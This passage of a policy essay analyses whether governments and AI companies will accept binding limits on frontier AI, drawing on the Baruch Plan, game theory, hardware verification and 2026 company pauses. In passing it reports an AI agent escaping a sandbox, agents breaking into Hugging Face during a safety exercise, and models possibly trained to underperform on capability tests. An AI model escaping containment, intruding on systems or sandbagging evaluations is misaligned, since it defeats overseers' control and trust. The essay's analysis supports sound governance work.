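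Baruch defended this order by arguing that a country asked to relinquish a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". The United States was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, says the United States would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. The Soviet Union could have made the same argument, because it would have had to give up its own route to the bomb first and then rely on the United States to keep its promise.

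Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, summarised Gromyko's proposal in a telegram to Washington as an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. This would have disarmed the United States before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was building.

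Smaller steps might have reduced that risk, as a slower shift in power does in Powell's model. But the negotiators could not have made every step small. The United States could not have taken back what it had told other countries, and it would still have known how to build a bomb. Baruch also warned that once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one could have a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

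The Soviet Union also objected to the voting rules. Gromyko rejected the plan again on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the controlling body would have decided by majority vote, and that the majority would have been on the American side. Soviet leaders saw such an international authority as little safer than an American one. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

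David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, draws on cables between Molotov and Stalin from late 1946. The cables show that Soviet leaders moved towards accepting inspection that autumn, within the Security Council system, where they had a veto. But Holloway does not conclude that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. At the end of December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the proposals from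 going further.

The failure had causes besides the order of the steps. Zaidi and Dafoe call it overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They also find that by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control. The case is an imperfect guide to AI as well, because private companies lead AI development and software is harder to detect than atomic plants and tests. The Soviet Union could also build its own bomb, so it did not have to choose between submission and a preventive war.

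The American monopoly also made the United States less willing to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued that the Soviet Union would need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb. Baruch came to believe that the United States could insist on its own terms because, as the Carnegie Endowment quotes him, "we've got it and they haven't". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb only three years after he presented his plan. If American officials had expected the monopoly to end so soon, they would have had more reason to trade it away while it still had value.

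## Whether states will accept binding limits on AI

More than one country has advanced AI, whereas only one had the atomic bomb in 1946. The United States leads in AI, and China is close behind. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss its dangers, but neither has agreed to limit what it builds.

Limits between rivals are most likely to last if the rivals are about equally strong, can detect each other's breaches, gain from continued dealings and expect no large shift in power. The United States and China only partly meet these conditions, and experts disagree about most of them.

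### Where the two rivals stand in late 2026

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. The two countries are therefore nearly equal, but this may not help them agree, because a limit could keep China behind by freezing the gap or end the American lead by letting China catch up.

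Whether each side could detect the other's breaches is more disputed. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would need data centres too large to hide from satellites. But commercial developers also build very large data centres, and a satellite cannot show what they are training inside. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because military and civilian systems look alike and both are in wide use. They also concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

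The United States and China both gain from continued trade. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that they discussed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction at their September summit, and that they had already extended a trade truce by two months. The United States also wants China to restore shipments of rare earths and other critical minerals. Either government could tie such trade to a limit on AI, which would give the other more to lose by cheating. But a two-month extension gives neither government much assurance of future trade. The United States also already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so it can't use the threat of cutting off those chips to enforce a limit.

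The fear of a large shift in power has grown. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI which builds better AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). If he is right, a lead of seven months could soon become much more valuable. Katzke and Futerman cite other writers who expect AI to spread gradually through economies, as electricity did, so that a country could stay competitive without leading. In that case neither government would need to fear sudden defeat, but they would also lack an urgent reason to sign a treaty.

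### The case for calling it a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. They take that assumption from people who want the United States to race, and do not claim to know whether it is true.

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
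2. Governments understand this, act rationally and want above all to survive.
3. A rival that saw itself losing might therefore attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.
4. A system able to defeat any army would also be able to destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it.
5. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens and could seize power at home.
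6. So each state would rather that nobody raced, and will race only if it expects the other to.

A trust dilemma is also called an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This reading assumes that their table lists the second player's payoff first in each cell.) With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

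That low threshold assumes that being left behind is hardly worse than racing. But Katzke and Futerman also describe being at an adversary's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to a state. If that outcome were worth −20 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 72 per cent confident before it held back. They could reply that a race might itself end in war or loss of control, so its payoff should also be close to the worst. The trust an agreement needs therefore depends on how much worse losing the race is than racing.

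The dangers of AI would restrain governments in different ways. A government that holds back because a rival might bomb its data centres is being coerced. A government that fears losing control of its own AI system has a reason to hold back even if it has no rivals and cares about nobody else. That fear could protect countries that have nothing to threaten or withhold, but only if the leading government believes in the danger. The risk of a coup is a less reliable restraint, because the leader who would control the system might welcome the extra power.

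Katzke and Futerman think a leading state could avoid provoking an attack only if its rival did not understand the stakes, could not see the project or expected to win. McGuire's description of China fits a rival that expects to win, which suggests that an attack is unlikely for now. But Katzke and Futerman warn that a race this close would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.

### Governments that doubt the danger or expect to win

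An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how a cautious government might still race to build superintelligence. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers China's building it as bad as losing control, so a government that cares only about survival will build it. An agreement with good enough inspections could bring the 20 per cent below 10, and the same government would then hold back.

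Inspections would not persuade a government to hold back if it expected to win the race safely. If it valued racing alone at 12 in the earlier example, more than the 10 it would get from mutual restraint, it would race whatever its rival did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. One such government is enough to start a race, because the other would have to race too, even if it preferred mutual restraint.

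A model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) helps show how confident a government would have to be. In the model, a kept agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth V, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. The chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides is d, and the chance that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win is q. A state does better by keeping the agreement if V × (1 − d) × q is less than 1.

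The table gives the chance of winning above which a state would gain by breaking the agreement.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race (d) | Winning is worth 1.5 | Winning is worth 2 | Winning is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% | 37% |
| 20% | 83% | 63% | 42% |
| One third | 100% | 75% | 50% |

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. They base the second figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent or more. The first figure is easier to dispute, since they admit that a state which valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might value winning at anywhere from 2 to 10.

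Doubt about the danger need not by itself wreck an agreement. A government that saw no risk of catastrophe, and valued winning at 1.5 and the agreement at 1, would still keep the agreement if its chance of winning was below two in three, because it would have so much to lose. Overconfidence about winning is a bigger problem. At Aarne and Petrie's example values, a government that put its chance of winning at 80 per cent would expect 1.08 from racing, slightly more than from the agreement. It would sign only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent.

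They suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions in that case. It would expect only 0.27 from a race, so it could give up several times the missing 0.08 and still do better than by racing. For example, China might accept a limit that preserved some of the American lead.

Aarne and Petrie recognise that defeat by a human rival would probably be better than a global catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74 per cent in the table would fall to about 61 per cent. So if a leading state convinced others that it would be merciful in victory, they might be more willing to risk a race.

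President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press. This suggests that his administration values winning highly and has little fear of the race itself, though a public boast is poor evidence of what a government privately expects. If the administration thinks this way, better inspections alone will not persuade it to sign a binding agreement.

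### How a treaty might end

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it could end. Finke considers an agreement among the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. The cap would slow progress without stopping it, because developers would keep finding better data and methods. Finke looked at eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most only explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

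He compares several conditions for raising the cap.

| Condition | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute that it has arrived | AI may be no safer by then, and developers can prepare for the end |
| Experts agree that AI is safe enough | It addresses the danger directly | Governments may not accept the experts' judgement |
| No serious AI incidents | Incidents are fairly easy to observe | A calm period under the cap does not prove that AI would be safe without it |
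| A joint international AI project | It removes much of the pressure to race | It needs unusual cooperation and creates a very powerful body |
| A new organisation proposes conditions later | Governments can learn from the first years | They may never agree on the conditions |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement and a new organisation that would propose conditions for relaxing it during that time. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to reach the frontier. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. He would leave out this right if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

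A known end date undermines restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it matters less in an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back even in the last round if it trusts the other to do the same. Still, suddenly lifting the treaty's cap after five years of better chips and methods could let one side pull far ahead. Finke prefers to raise the cap in steps, which would reduce this risk, but his fallback allows the parties to lift it all at once.

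The right to withdraw makes the limit less binding, though four months' notice is more than half the estimated American lead and would give China useful warning. Finke accepts that, without special hardware, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, and he is uncertain whether they will.

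### Chips that could prove what they had done

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose using hardware to do the work of a neutral inspector. A second, smaller processor would sit between each AI chip and the outside world, monitor what went in and out, and sign statements about it. Processors on many chips could combine their records to confirm, for example, that a developer had stayed below an agreed training limit, without revealing the model or the exact amount of computing used.

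A sealed case would protect both processors. If someone tried to open it, the device would erase the secret keys it used to sign statements and might also permanently disable the AI chip. The owner would have to install updates regularly, perhaps every three months, or the chip would stop working.

Nobody had built such a device when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025. They were confident that some version was possible but expected early ones to be less secure. The hardest part may be making a case that can resist tampering by a foreign intelligence agency, since physical protection is a less mature science than cryptography. Rival governments would also have to trust the design. They could develop it together, or each could supply its own processor, with the device working only when the two agreed.

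Inspectors would then have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand devices, chosen at random. If a government slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the tests would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. Secretly training a large model would take many chips, so the risk of discovery would be high, but stealing a finished model might take only one chip.

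Governments would also need a register of existing powerful chips that lack the device. Even with a perfect device, a developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues describe preventing this as a very difficult open problem. A chip also cannot always detect whether a calculation is harmful, because the harm may depend on how somebody uses the result.

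### Proof of compliance or rules in the hardware

Governments could use this hardware in two ways. In a verification agreement, each government would use the hardware to prove that it was following the rules, and if one broke them, the others would retaliate or abandon the limits too. In a ruleset agreement, the chips would block any use that broke the rules, and changing the rules would require approval from all or most members.

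A ruleset built into chips is more binding because a government that changed its mind could not simply turn it off. The government would have to make new chips without the limit, which would take time and give others a chance to react.

Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset, because it gives whichever side cheats first a smaller advantage. If one side breaks the agreement and the other finds out quickly, both can race with all their chips, so the cheat's chance of winning stays close to even. Under a ruleset, a government that secretly found a flaw could free its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. If updates needed unanimous approval, it could also block one that would release its rival's chips. With the model's example values, a cheat with a 55 per cent chance of winning expects a payoff of 0.74 from racing and should keep the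 agreement, while one with an 80 per cent chance expects 1.08 and should break it.

A verification agreement could also collapse faster, since every government would keep a large stock of unrestricted chips. That would make the race after a breach more dangerous, which gives both sides another reason not to breach the agreement. Aarne and Petrie prefer a ruleset only if breaking the limit for a few hours could bring catastrophe or a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. They did not find this plausible in 2025, but a government that expects AI to improve itself very quickly may be less sure.

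### The American and Chinese talks

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to much more modest steps. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements after President Xi's visit in September. The two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange no later than November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement does not.

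The announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Agents had already done this to private targets. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials there might have struggled to tell an accident from an attack.

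Triolo said the channel would work only if each government first made its own companies report serious incidents and the two governments then agreed on when to notify each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

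None of this limits what either country may build, and either could stop taking part. McGuire thinks the relationship may not support much more than the summit produced. Still, prompt warnings could keep an accident from starting a conflict, and shared testing methods could help each government learn how seriously the other takes the danger. That would be useful if mistrust is the main obstacle, but not if either government simply prefers to win.

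### Britain's proposed compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, after a summit in Miami in December 2026. In September Burnham had presented his country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. His November announcement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, gave the proposal a name, the Manchester Compact, and listed four aims:

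- people can direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign the compact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was to publish proposed standards before the Miami meeting. Britain is seeking this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

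The compact needs both American and Chinese support, and few people know what form it will take, according to enikos.gr's account of Politico's reporting, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Burnham was likely to avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead. The American position was discouraging, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington would press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

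Independent checks would be the most demanding of the four aims if the compact gave the experts real access and penalized anyone who refused it. Without that access and penalty, the compact would be a shallow treaty that the United States and China could sign while carrying on much as before. A compact without American or Chinese support could still set common rules for its members, but it would not directly limit the countries that lead in AI.

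### What other countries could withhold

According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), Britain cannot compete with the United States or China in computing power or number of AI developers. Most other countries are even further behind. These countries could still have leverage if they control something the leaders need, cannot easily replace and would lose access to if they raced to develop AI.

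Chip-making equipment is the best candidate for leverage. No country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, according to Aarne and Petrie, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing them. The Netherlands could therefore slow both American and Chinese progress by refusing to sell. So far the Dutch debate has been about China. The National reports Dutch opposition to a new measure, backed by the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, that would restrict China's access to chips. Even if the Dutch may be unwilling to give up Chinese customers at America's request, they might not cut off American customers to obtain a treaty.

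Carrying out such a threat would also be expensive. ASML would lose sales, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding parts that ASML needs. A country that relies on American military protection would have even more to fear. Refusing to sell new machines would not switch off the chips that developers already have, so the pressure would take years to build, and a race might end before then.

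Markets and data centre sites are easier to replace. A country could refuse to buy AI services from a state that rejected limits, or to host its data centres. But the country would lose the services or the investment, and others would gladly take its place, much as stray merchants undermined the boycotts of Bruges. A large group of countries could do more if its members kept to a common policy.

Britain has expertise to offer. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives around $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. Burnham has offered Britain's help to other governments. Those governments might value independent tests of AI models, but the United States could pay for more testing of its own if Britain withdrew. China may also doubt that a close American ally is neutral.

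The pressure needed to stop the leading government from racing depends on how much it believes victory is worth. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning gains only 0.08 by racing if it values victory at 1.5, so even a small loss of supplies or trade could change its decision. If it values victory at 3, it gains 1.16, which is more than the agreement's entire value, and other countries would have to impose a far larger loss to dissuade it.

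Aarne and Petrie mention that governments could make this leverage last by deliberately spreading chip production across countries, so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. A state that wanted to escape a ruleset would then need others' help to make unrestricted chips. Smaller countries in the supply chain would have a real say in whether the limit held, but the leading states would have to accept depending on others, which each has strong reasons to avoid.

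## Whether AI developers will accept binding limits

Governments have not agreed to limit one another's AI, but each can limit the companies on its territory, and the companies can limit themselves. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model now costs, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, lead the others. Both paused some of their work in 2026 and called for limits on the whole industry that November.

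### Limits the companies set themselves

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration that they would let outside experts test their models before release, protect the models from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. The promises carried no penalties, and any company could have dropped them. They also required little beyond what the companies were already doing or planning, much like the shallow treaties that governments find easy to keep.

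Two months later, Anthropic went further and pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic* explains. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped competitors would feel pressure to do the same, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

But Anthropic remained free to rewrite its own policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, it had published thresholds for level 4, but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the company's October 2024 revision.

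Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge therefore no longer applies in a close race, when pausing would put the company at the greatest disadvantage.

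OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a sandbox meant to cut it off from outside systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It also pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems with the model's behaviour, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #188*. By late November it had released the next version.

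No incident preceded Anthropic's pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

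| Limit | What prompted it | What it cost | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to the White House, 2023 | Government pressure after the release of ChatGPT | Little | Each company |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Concern about future models | Nothing unless a model outran its safeguards | Anthropic, which dropped it in 2026 |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | An agent's escape | "A real competitive cost", with no figure | OpenAI |
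| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

All four limits are voluntary, but the two pauses show that a leading company will sometimes give up time in a close race. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is harder to judge how much the companies gave up, because a developer whose agents break into other people's systems, or whose models a rival can steal, has commercial reasons to stop and repair its security. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during one such effort. Some of that security work would have been necessary whatever OpenAI thought about the wider dangers of AI.

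Outsiders also cannot easily tell a pause from an ordinary delay. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Anthropic set the schedule itself, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

The clearest case of a costly pause came earlier, in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had a chatbot ready that was more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that Amodei's decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic's restraint achieved little because OpenAI did not share it.

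### Staff, customers and shareholders

A company that can drop its own limits may still keep them if dropping them would drive away people it needs. The "race to the top" that Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* relies on this pressure. Many recruits have told him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. He sees a similar effect, less often, with customers and the media.

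Skilled researchers are scarce, so they have more leverage than most employees. But thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a recruit who praises a safety practice may only be saying what his new employer likes to hear. Researchers who resign in protest also face the problem of competition between firms. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote in a post quoted by Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* that many of his colleagues want to do right by the world, but feel that their firms are caught in a race and that less conscientious firms will replace any that stop.

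The same reasoning applies to individual researchers, because the company can usually replace any one of them. A resignation can alert the public, but it also removes someone who might have objected from inside. Like merchants in a medieval boycott, researchers would have much more influence if they left together, but those who own shares in the company have a financial reason to stay.

Customers are a weaker check. A bank that buys an AI system will care whether the system leaks its data, but it bears hardly any of the risk that a later model will escape control or help someone make a weapon. Customers who want the best or cheapest model may even leave a developer that limits itself. Hot Air says that many American companies now depend on Chinese models that cost as little as one-thirtieth as much to run.

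Shareholders gained more influence over Anthropic when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before Amodei announced the training delay. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45. This is some evidence against the assumption, common among critics of safety pledges, that investors will not tolerate delay.

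Investors at least did not punish a six-week delay, but the rise in the share price doesn't show that they would accept a long one. Some may have bought the shares because they expected regulation to help Anthropic against its competitors, and others for reasons unrelated to the essay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. That gives them a legal defense for pausing but does not oblige them to pause.

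### Asking for a law that one would not follow alone

Two companies must each decide whether to pause. If both pause, each gets 4, because they have time to make their models safer and neither falls behind. If both race, each gets 2. A company that pauses while its rival races gets 0.

The outcome depends on what a company gets by racing while its rival pauses. Suppose first that this is worth 3, and let p be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4 if the rival also pauses and 0 if it races, so it is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 2 if the rival also races, so its average is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. A company does at least as well by pausing once p reaches two thirds. This is an assurance game, and a company that is confident enough that its rival will pause will do the same without any law.

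If racing alone is worth 5 instead, racing yields 3p + 2 on average, which is more than the 4p from pausing, whatever the probability p that the rival pauses. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so better information about the rival cannot help, but a penalty for racing can. The table shows how confident a company must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too.

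| Penalty for racing | Racing alone is worth 3 | Racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | It always races |
| 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 50% |
| More than 2 | It always pauses | It always pauses |

A penalty above 2 makes pausing the better choice for each company, whatever its rival does. Both then pause and get 4 each, and neither incurs the penalty. So a company can sincerely want a law that would punish it for racing, and still race until the law passes. Amodei asks for rules of this kind, and thezvi quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

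Such a request is weak evidence of sincerity, though. A company that expects no law to pass can call for one and get credit for it without giving anything up. It would also benefit if its call persuaded a rival to pause first.

Smaller penalties can help too. If racing alone is worth 5, a penalty of 1.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a company pauses if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to pause. The penalty also makes it useful to have outside evaluators who can confirm that the rival has stopped.

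Even companies that only need to trust each other may need the government's help, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. He suggested that the American government might grant exemptions.

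A law also has to cover enough of the competition. Suppose a third company outside the law kept racing and took so much business that pausing together was worth only 1.5 to each of the first two. Both would then prefer racing, which is worth 2 to each, and neither would want the law. Hot Air objects that Amodei's proposals would bind only American developers, while Chinese developers have released new flagship models almost every month in 2026.

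Amodei answers that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that export controls on chips can help preserve it. He also says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. If he is right about the lead, American companies can accept some delay without losing it, but they could not keep adding delays for long unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

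### Rules that keep competitors out

The example also shows why critics distrust companies that ask for regulation. If racing alone is worth 5, a company gains most from a law that makes only its rival pause. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules serve the industry they are supposed to control, often by keeping out newcomers.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, criticising Amodei's proposals. He argues that frontier developers can afford large legal teams, so rules written for them let them shape the law and keep new competitors out. Compliance costs do burden small companies more. If meeting the rules cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it, and one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

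A threshold that exempts small companies would address this point, but only if lawmakers set it high enough. Amodei says the regulation he has supported applies entirely or mainly to frontier companies. Hot Air reports that Anthropic circulated draft legislation defining a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations. The most advanced models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. If the report is accurate, the draft would apply well beyond frontier companies.

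Hot Air also complains that the outside evaluators come from a small community with personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Few people outside the companies know enough to inspect them, so some overlap may be unavoidable. That is a reason for the government to appoint and pay the evaluators, which Amodei's proposals allow.

Other parts of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture. Companies seeking protection usually want one national law that overrides stricter state laws, along with immunity from lawsuits if they comply. He opposes both. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that he wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. According to thezvi, he also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take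 reasonable care, even if they obey every regulation.

The effects of Amodei's proposed waiting period would depend on its wording. A rule that applied only to models that outdid every competitor's would slow the leader and let others catch up, while one that applied to each company's own improvements would slow followers too and help to preserve the current ranking. Details like these are a better way to judge the charge of regulatory capture than guesses about his motives, because a law that makes AI safer could also make Anthropic richer.

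### The limits proposed since September

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Press reports at the time said it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It also gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards, and called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The accord has no legal penalties, and Trump described it as "morally binding".

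The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, might be able to enforce parts of the Accord indirectly. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when a company broke its own published privacy policy. It could do the same to a developer that advertised an outside audit it had never had. But the FTC would have to identify a specific promise that mattered to customers, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It also could not use this power against a company for openly abandoning the Accord, because that would not be deceptive.

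On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more precise limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree not to take their models past a set level of ability until they can understand and monitor them better. One example he gives of the progress required is a successor to today's monitoring method, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

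He would define the level partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next piece rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the recent model. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further unpredictable abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

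A shared score would let companies see whether a rival was nearing the limit. Limits on computing power are less useful for this because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Perplexity also has weaknesses, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. It depends on the test text, and he reports scores on OpenAI's internal code, which other companies do not have. Microsoft's head of AI has also said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

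The bigger problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training, including training in step-by-step reasoning. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity but does not say which ones.

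On 30 November Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, turned the proposal into company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out the principles that limits on how far AI may exceed people should change as safety methods improve, and that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. Constantin observes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

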